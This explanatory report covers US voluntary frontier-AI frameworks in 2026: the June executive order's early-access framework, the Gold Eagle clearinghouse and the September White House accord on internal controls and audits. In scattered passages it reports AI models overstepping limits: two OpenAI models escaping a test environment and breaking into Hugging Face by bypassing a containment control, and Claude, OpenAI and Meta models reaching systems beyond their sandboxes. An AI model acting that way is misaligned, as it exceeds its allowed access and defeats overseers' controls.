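# Will frontier AI developers join voluntary federal frameworks, and what decides it?

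## Voluntary AI frameworks and what joining one means

A voluntary AI framework is a set of safety or security practices that a government asks AI companies to adopt, although no law requires them to. The United States has relied on such requests since July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed, for example, to have outsiders test their models for dangers and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Britain, South Korea and the European Union later made their own requests.

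The Trump administration made two voluntary AI frameworks in 2026. The first came from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (the June order), in which President Trump told federal agencies to design a way for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The agencies finished this framework (the August framework) around 1 August, and the White House has kept the text secret. The second is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the White House accord), a short public text on internal controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump and executives of six companies signed the accord on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

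### Frontier developers

Governments aim these requests mainly at frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. What counts as frontier changes with every major release, and officials have defined it in different ways.

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models for comparison (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Read literally, they did not apply to a company's next model if it merely matched its rivals'. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own best model, so a company well behind the leaders also took on duties for its next improvement. Under the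 June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) instead sets a classified threshold of cyber capability, and any model that passes it is a "covered frontier model", whoever built it.

Many signatories are not frontier developers. The 2023 list includes Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI, which became known for supplying training data. Wang and colleagues object that some of the promises fitted such companies badly, since guarding a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) means little to a company that hardly trains models. A count of signatures can therefore overstate how much of the frontier a framework covers.

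### How a promise differs from a law, a contract and a standard

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes to a government or the public without a statute requiring it to. Three other instruments look similar in news reports but work differently.

A law, such as the EU's AI Act, applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. An American executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can create duties for companies only where an existing law gives the government that power. President Biden used one in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (PPC Land, 2026). Under Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation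 and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, and the order as a whole gives nobody a right they could enforce in court.

Contracts, like promises, begin with consent, but they bind named parties to particular terms, and either side can sue if the other breaks them. A developer that sells its model to a government department, for example, has to honour the terms of sale. Testing agreements are similar to contracts in that a developer and a government body agree in writing how official evaluators will get access to a model before its release. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed the first ones in 2024. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has continued the practice, and the administration announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Although these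 agreements have specific terms and are signed by both sides, they count as voluntary frameworks because no statute requires a developer to enter one.

A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can follow it without promising anything to anyone. Standards gain force when a law, a contract or a commitment refers to them. Sometimes the commitment comes first, as when the companies behind the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to work out standards that do not exist yet.

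A voluntary promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and ignoring a public safety promise could in principle count as deception. This constrains companies much less than a statute with penalties would. Mascellino reports that Trump told journalists the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

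### Why governments ask instead of legislating

Asking companies for voluntary commitments is quicker than legislating. Trump's June order gave the agencies 60 days to design a framework, and Congress seldom passes a statute on a new technology that quickly. Officials and companies have also treated voluntary commitments as interim measures before later law. The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the companies in the White House accord accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

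Flexibility is another argument for voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different ways to reach a goal, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. Flexibility matters more for frontier models than for most products, because experts have not settled what to measure. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers the definition of a covered frontier model the hardest problem in the June order, according to PPC Land. A model that looks harmless when tested alone can become a strong hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. If legislators write a poor definition into a statute, fixing it may take years.

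Officials also lack information that developers have, because only the developer holds an unreleased model. Nguyen supports early access, arguing that it lets the government observe a capability that would otherwise stay hidden until release.

Politics probably explains more about 2026 than any of this. The administration came to office promising to cut AI regulation, and even a voluntary process met resistance. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein describe how Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the June order about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, meaning that developers would need government approval to release a model even though no law required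 it. The draft already contained a clause ruling out licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary measures, which one might have expected to be the minimum, had become the most this administration would accept.

They also argue that without a framework, officials still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. This seems right, though it supports written terms more than voluntary ones.

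Because these frameworks are voluntary, a company faces no legal penalty for refusing to join or for breaking its promises after joining. A company that joins may keep only some of its promises, or none, or keep them in a way that outsiders cannot check.

### Four levels of uptake

Uptake means how many developers join a framework and how far they go. When a newspaper reports that a company has "joined", the word can cover any of four things:

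1. Endorsing: the company publicly supports the text or its aims.
2. Signing: someone with authority puts the company's name to the text.
3. Taking part: the company does something that the framework sets up, such as handing over a model for testing or hiring an auditor.
4. Complying: the company does everything it promised, for every model the promise covers, for as long as the promise runs.

Each level needs different evidence. A press statement is enough to establish the first level, and a signature page is enough for the second. The third requires someone to observe the company acting, and the fourth requires continued observation.

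Attending a meeting about an accord does not amount to joining it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which company leaders agreed the accord, but neither company signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). The six companies that did sign have since begun to take part. On 3 December their representatives met the administration's AI task force and agreed dates for carrying out the accord (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). It is too early to tell whether they are complying. The first deadlines fall on 31 December, and the outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

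An invented example shows how a company can join a framework but stop short of complying with it. A developer called Larkspur praises a framework under which companies let an outside auditor test every new model before release, and its chief executive signs it. Larkspur hires an auditor, who finds two faults in the next model, and Larkspur fixes them. Four months later a rival brings out a better product, and Larkspur releases its following model when the auditor is only halfway through the tests. Larkspur has endorsed the framework, signed it and taken part in it, but has not complied with it. Neither the list of signatories nor the first audit would reveal this.

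Companies can also skip levels. A developer could give models to government testers under the August framework without publicly endorsing it, and a company that has signed nothing may already follow every practice in a framework for its own reasons.

### The frameworks since 2023

The table covers the seven texts that matter most for American developers. Others include a G7 code of conduct and a Canadian code for generative AI.

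| Date | Text | Who asked | How many joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The 2023 commitments | Biden White House | 16 companies by July 2024 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at the summit, 20 later |
| August 2024 | First testing agreements | US AI Safety Institute | 2 companies: OpenAI and Anthropic |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code) | European Commission | 26 by 1 August 2025, plus xAI for one chapter |
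| 2 June 2026 | The June order | President Trump | Nothing to sign: an instruction to agencies |
| About 1 August 2026 | The August framework | Treasury, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA | No public count |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House accord | Trump White House | 6 companies |

Seven companies signed the 2023 commitments in July of that year, eight more signed in September, and Apple followed a year later (White House, 2024). There is no comparable figure for the August framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House had invited companies to review the finished text, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), but reviewing the text does not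 commit a company to the framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had still not published it by September.

The numbers in the last column can't be used to rank the frameworks. Most of them count signatures, but the row for the 2024 testing agreements counts companies that agreed to open their models to a government body, which is much closer to taking part. The column also doesn't show how many companies were asked. Six signatures could mean that six companies were willing out of six or out of twenty, and governments rarely publish the names of those who declined. A company that signs one framework may also not sign the next. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven companies to sign in July 2023, but they did not join every later framework.

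### Two questions to ask of any framework

Who will join? And will joining change what the companies do?

The first is a forecast about a decision, and it is useful only if it specifies the level of participation. A developer could easily sign a framework but decline to hand over its next model a month early.

The second requires a comparison with what the company would have done anyway, so compliance alone does not settle it. If Larkspur had been hiring outside auditors for years before the framework existed, it could keep every promise without changing anything. Another company might change a great deal while keeping only half of its promises. Wang and colleagues want signatories to publish reports partly because the public record often does not show whether a company did what it promised, and seldom shows whether it did so because of the commitment. When they scored the 2023 signatories,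 a zero meant that they had found no adequate public evidence from the company, which may still have done the work without disclosing it.

A demanding framework could change companies' conduct more but attract fewer of them, while many companies can sign an undemanding one without changing what they do. PPC Land reports that Craig McDonogh, founder of Ethicore Advisors, expects companies that already test their models thoroughly to take part under the June order and receive the government's approval, while companies that test less will decline and face no consequences. If he is right, the developers most willing to join will be the ones that least need to change their conduct.

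## What the June 2026 executive order asks developers to do

Most of the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, concerns the government's own computer systems. Section 3 covers frontier models. It calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could find out whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it before release, and help choose the outside organisations that receive it next.

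Anthropic's Claude Mythos did much to prompt the order. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that the model, announced in April 2026, is so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic let only a small group of partners use it, including big technology companies and banks. Such a model is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If a bank can search its own systems with the model a month before criminals can, it has a month to repair the flaws it finds.

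### How a developer learns whether its model is covered

The threshold for a covered frontier model depends on a classified benchmark that tests AI models for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials before setting it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not on that list, although it has a consulting role in Section 3 as a whole.

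A developer starts the process by asking the government about a model, which may still be in development. Under Section 3, no agency can require a developer to submit a model, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer and provides no appeal against it. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can't simply run it in-house to see how its model performs. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to start measuring their models' cyber capabilities themselves and to make sure some staff hold security clearances.

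David Sacks wrote on the day of the signing that the people in the discussions had agreed to set the threshold so that it covered only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos. He wrote in the same post, quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, that a routine update, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, would not count. The White House also denied that it was overseeing all new models. Neither limit is in the order's text. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a dangerous precedent, because the government could use the policy against companies it is clashing with, like Anthropic.

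The August framework doesn't seem to have settled which models are covered. People briefed on it told Axios that a covered model is closed-source and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that neither phrase is clearly defined (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). That is vaguer than a cyber capability threshold. OpenAI or Anthropic can safely assume their best models are covered, but a company slightly behind them would have to ask. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

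### Government access for up to 30 days

If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many news reports described this period as the 30 days before public release, but public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another six weeks would release the model publicly more than ten weeks after first giving the government access. The order also sets no minimum for government access, so a developer could offer three days and still be within its terms.

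The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to test models for offensive and defensive cyber uses. Section 3 does not require a developer to change a model or hold it back if officials dislike what they find. Axios reported that in August officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

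The framework's final text also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, though some observers had expected one (Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)). The omission attracted attention because two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Companies contributed to the framework's wording by returning edits on a draft that officials sent them.

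Handing over an unreleased model is a serious risk for a developer, since a thief who copied it would have the company's most valuable product. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. Axios' sources said that the government would store models in high-security environments, keep detailed logs of who opened them and limit employees' access during the review. They also said that officials from several parts of the administration would be involved, which increases the number of people a developer has to trust.

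These precautions may not satisfy every company. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive model details would attract attackers. It adds that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate signed agreement or on existing law.

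### Choosing the trusted partners

A small group of outside organisations gets the model after the government does. The developer and the government choose these trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The eventual users could therefore be much more varied than the large companies that first received Mythos.

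Anthropic already ran a programme of this kind for Mythos, called Project Glasswing, and announced on the day of the signing that it had added another 150 organisations. The White House had earlier blocked it from admitting more companies, citing national security, according to press reports relayed by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. A written procedure could make such interventions more predictable, but the order contains no criteria for selecting partners and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government. In August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners.

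Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the earlier draft, accept that joint selection gives officials a way to favour some organisations over others, and that those left out may be less prepared for new attacks. They think the security benefit outweighs these drawbacks. A developer has a commercial reason to be more cautious, because its customers want early access to powerful models and it would normally decide alone who gets it.

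### The clause on licensing

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it may not be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new AI models, expressly including frontier models.

The disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It stops an agency from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system, but Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw models in June without breaching the disclaimer.

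### The draft that Trump pulled in May

The draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May was almost the same. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text in full. The only substantive change in Section 3 is the access period, which was up to 90 days in the draft and is up to 30 in the order. The draft set no minimum period, although some news reports gave the range as 14 to 90 days.

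According to Kahn, besides de facto licensing, Sacks feared that voluntary review would slow releases and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. He also reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating with the government (Gizmodo). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the day before the planned ceremony (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). Musk denied killing the order, according to the headline of The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026).

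An industry source questioned, in comments to Axios, why the Treasury should lead on security vulnerabilities, a subject on which CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have more experience. The source also said there were questions about whether a company could let allied countries test a model during the 90 days the American government had it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the draft, Kahn reports. But 90 days is a long time in this industry, and Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a company taking part would release its model later than a competitor that stayed out. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who said that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, government testers could have had several models waiting at once.

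White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were growing more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the new version on 1 June, once he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day period. Sacks then called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply "without delaying new model releases" (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)).

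The shorter period addresses only one of Sacks's objections, the delay. The order could become de facto licensing as easily as the draft could have, and a later president could try to make either one mandatory. Since Sacks endorsed the order anyway, delay was probably the objection that mattered most, at least to the companies whose worries he was passing on.

A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gave a somewhat different account, crediting Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The May draft was also voluntary, so he would have been defending an existing term against colleagues who wanted a stricter one. This is plausible because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models, according to a Politico report summarised in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive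 order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

### The testing that already existed

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

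CAISI announced its three newer agreements on 5 May 2026, about two weeks before the cancelled ceremony. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and a spokesperson confirmed that both were still in effect (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The announcement does not break the figure down by company or by whether the tests took place before or after release, so it does not show how regularly any one developer hands over its models. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals would otherwise prevent testers from seeing what a model could do for someone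 who got around them. Specialists from other agencies take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Section 3 also brings in the NSA and a secret threshold, and gives the government a say in who uses the model next. But its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, while CAISI looks at national security risks more generally. Kahn describes a struggle over the change of agency between the Commerce Department, which wanted to keep control of testing, and the intelligence agencies. CAISI's experts may lack the classified information or advanced cyber expertise that the security agencies can draw on.

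Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, before the August briefing, people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, the five companies with CAISI agreements could prepare models for testing much as they do now, but would have to get used to the security agencies and the joint choice of partners. A company without an agreement would have no existing CAISI testing process to build on.

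### What the cybersecurity clearinghouse offers

Companies can also cooperate under the order without giving the government a model. Under Section 2, the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle (Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*).

AI models can find flaws faster than organisations can repair them, and companies may waste effort searching the same software. Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate the searches, verify reported flaws, remove duplicates and identify the urgent ones. It then passes the results to software vendors through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University reporting platform that CISA already used (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, 2026). The White House (2026) promises participants less duplicate scanning and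 prioritised information on threats and how to fix them. For a frontier developer, the main attraction is probably an organised way to report the flaws its models find in other companies' software.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not require anyone to make them, and Anthropic is expected to participate, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, it was unclear how private companies would join or how the government would protect the information they submitted (Consumer Finance Monitor, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, 2026).

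Legal risk is another reason to hesitate. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank reporting its vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies to check with their lawyers whether the law covered everything they might do through Gold Eagle.

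The clearinghouse gives developers little reason to join the early-access framework, because the order does not require them to join the framework to take part in the clearinghouse. Levi and colleagues think companies that withhold their models might still be at a disadvantage in getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or winning government contracts. The order does not set out any such disadvantage, so they are predicting how officials will behave.

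### Why open-weight models are outside the framework

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the August framework covers only closed ones. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the August briefing told companies they might add open models later. Mitchell also notes that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had met Trump, Bessent and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing suggests lobbying but doesn't prove that the lobbying changed anything.

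One practical argument for the exclusion is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and a framework that depends on cooperation with Washington has little to offer their developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). He sees restricting Chinese models as a separate fight about access and government purchasing.

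One critic of the exclusion, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. The exclusion also raises a safety objection that applies to American models, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

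Because of the exclusion, a developer that publishes the weights of all its models has nothing to submit, so its absence from the framework is not evidence that it refused to join.

### Which developers have taken part

We do not know which developers, if any, had given the government a model under the August framework by December 2026. We do know how the main developers responded to the order or its draft, and which of them already had testing agreements.

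| Developer | CAISI testing agreement | Known position on the order or its draft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since August 2024 | Favoured the May draft; said it looked forward to supporting the order's implementation |
| OpenAI | Since August 2024 | Favoured the May draft; said in June that it was helping to develop the framework |
| Google | Google DeepMind, announced May 2026 | Called the order an important step |
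| Microsoft | Announced May 2026 | Not known |
| xAI | Announced May 2026 | Musk spoke to Trump before the May draft fell, but denies having killed it |
| Meta | Not among the five companies named in 2024 and May 2026 | Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the May draft |

Anthropic and OpenAI have come closest to publicly promising to take part, but their statements only endorse the order. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government in June and limited its first release at officials' request (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't count as participation either, because OpenAI's executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not yet exist (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

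If a company later announces that the government tested its new model before release, the test may have taken place under its CAISI agreement rather than the August framework. To show that it joined the framework, the company would have to name it or describe something that only the framework provides for, such as choosing trusted partners together with officials.

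## What the September 2026 White House accord asks, and who signed it

The White House accord is easier to study than the August framework because its text and signatories are public. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and he posted it the same day on Truth Social, his social network. In one page of terms, the companies promise "four layers of controls and audits" for frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board of directors. They also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards.

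### Two names for one document

Some reports call the White House accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", including Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories, the date and the four layers are the same under both names. ANI quotes a sentence from the "Joint Commitment" about every company being responsible for developing its own technology safely, and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the same sentence from the accord.

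It isn't clear why there are two names. One guess is that the companies used the plainer one in their draft and the White House added the other. The White House's title uses the administration's new name for AI, which Trump made official the same day in a separate executive order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

### How Zuckerberg's draft became the accord

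*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had been sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they had lunch with Trump, and Huang helped gather support among the guests.

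Five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico much the same account and described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment. All these sources are anonymous, but two news organisations reported the same story, so the outline is probably right. The dinner was the week before the lunch, so the accord went from idea to signature in nine days at most.

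A company drafted the accord and officials helped edit it, the reverse of the August framework, which officials drafted and companies edited. Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied against the May draft of the June order, but he could write the accord without changing his mind because the May draft provided for government access to unreleased models, while the accord gives no government body access to anything.

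### What each layer requires

The four layers resemble the way a listed company checks its accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the result, and a committee of directors receives the reports. But the accord has no equivalent of the law that requires company audits, the regulator that oversees the auditors, or the published standards that set out how to do the work.

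#### Internal controls

Companies must set up "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), during training and after deployment. The examples quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Three signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

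The company's own team and its auditor can check these controls. The text does not define "robust" or "frontier model", and it sets no level of danger at which a company has to act. Companies must resolve issues promptly, but the text does not mention pausing training or delaying a release. It also doesn't explain how the developer of an open-weight model could monitor it after deployment, when other people are running it on their own machines, so Nvidia in particular will have to work that out itself.

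Having a control also doesn't guarantee that it works. Deutscher points out that OpenAI already had a mechanism for keeping its models off the internet during tests, but the model that broke into Hugging Face bypassed it.

#### Internal monitoring

Each company must "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and someone fixes any problems. The drafters probably had two separate groups in mind, because the passage on boards mentions internal auditors separately from the staff who operate the controls, but the text does not plainly require separate groups.

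The outside auditor and the board committee could check whether the team exists and does its job. Its power is harder to assess, because "empower" could describe a team that can stop a release or one that can only write a memo. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing. If that account is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the problem but lacked the authority to make the company act.

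#### Outside audit

The companies must have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is the only layer that involves anyone from outside the company, and its weakness is that the company decides how those measures are meant to operate.

The accord does not clearly ask the auditor to judge a company's standards. If a developer sets an alarm to go off after a model has tried to reach the internet a thousand times, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the alarm is operating as intended, even if it should have gone off at the first attempt.

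The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets companies choose between two kinds of work. Auditors mostly examine procedures and records, while evaluators test the model itself. The accord doesn't specify how much access either would get, how often they would return, who would read their findings or what would make them independent of a company that presumably pays them. Deutscher mentions one existing standard, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies, but the accord doesn't adopt it or any other.

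#### Board oversight

Finally, each company must designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that problems get fixed. Directors can replace a chief executive, so in principle this committee has more power than anyone else in the arrangement.

The committee's influence in practice depends on the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. The accord does not define independence, require the directors to know anything about AI, or specify what happens if managers ignore them. Shareholders could ask whether the committee is doing its work, but they would have little information to judge by, because none of the accord's four layers requires findings to be published or reported to the government.

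### Who signed and who did not

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX.

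The signatories include a good share of American frontier AI developers. Among them is Meta, which was not one of the five companies with a publicly announced CAISI testing agreement. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but neither company appears to have explained publicly why it didn't sign.

Any explanation is therefore a guess. Bezos is Amazon's chairman and no longer its chief executive, so he may not have wanted to commit the company on the spot, though this would not explain Nadella's decision. Both companies might have wanted more time for their lawyers to study a text that was only a few days old. They may also have thought it was aimed at others, since their cloud businesses sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But they also train their own models, and Nvidia signed even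 though its main business is chips. General hostility to voluntary commitments is the least likely reason, because Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments.

### Why it was easy to sign

The accord partly committed the companies to things they were already doing. Deutscher reports that the six had already put several of the practices in place, and that top AI developers already had safeguards of the kind the first layer describes. The outside audits may be an exception. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, which suggests that at least some of them did not yet have an auditor who met the accord's requirements.

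Signing also required the companies to give up little control over their products. They do not have to hand over a model, wait for an official's answer or let the government help choose their early customers. Signing does not delay a company's next model, so competitors that stay out gain no head start. Delay was probably the main objection to the May draft.

The accord had no deadlines or penalties either when the companies signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. It was vague enough for people who disagree about AI regulation to support it for opposite reasons. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu read as a claim that the job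 was done.

Who wrote the text also mattered. Meta had refused to sign the EU code a year earlier, but it was unlikely to refuse a text by its own chief executive. The other leaders received the draft from a competitor and heard Huang, whose company supplies chips to much of the industry, recommend it. They also had reason to want good news that week, after a series of security incidents and with The New York Times reporting on OpenAI's ignored warnings. Sitting at a table with the president presumably added some pressure, but it can't have been overwhelming, since Nadella and Bezos were there too.

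### The case for the accord

The accord's most obvious advantage is speed. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus had been "elusive". The companies, by contrast, agreed on a text in about a week. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

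Zuckerberg defended the accord as a first step that "the whole industry could come to". Huang said developers were "moving together as one". Broad participation is valuable because a company that follows a safety practice alone may be at a disadvantage. The claim of unity would be stronger if Microsoft and Amazon had signed, but six competitors agreed to the same text, including Amodei and Musk, who disagree about many things.

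Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had criticised the discretion that the June order gave the NSA director. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but argued that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. His two positions are consistent, since the accord gives no official any discretion.

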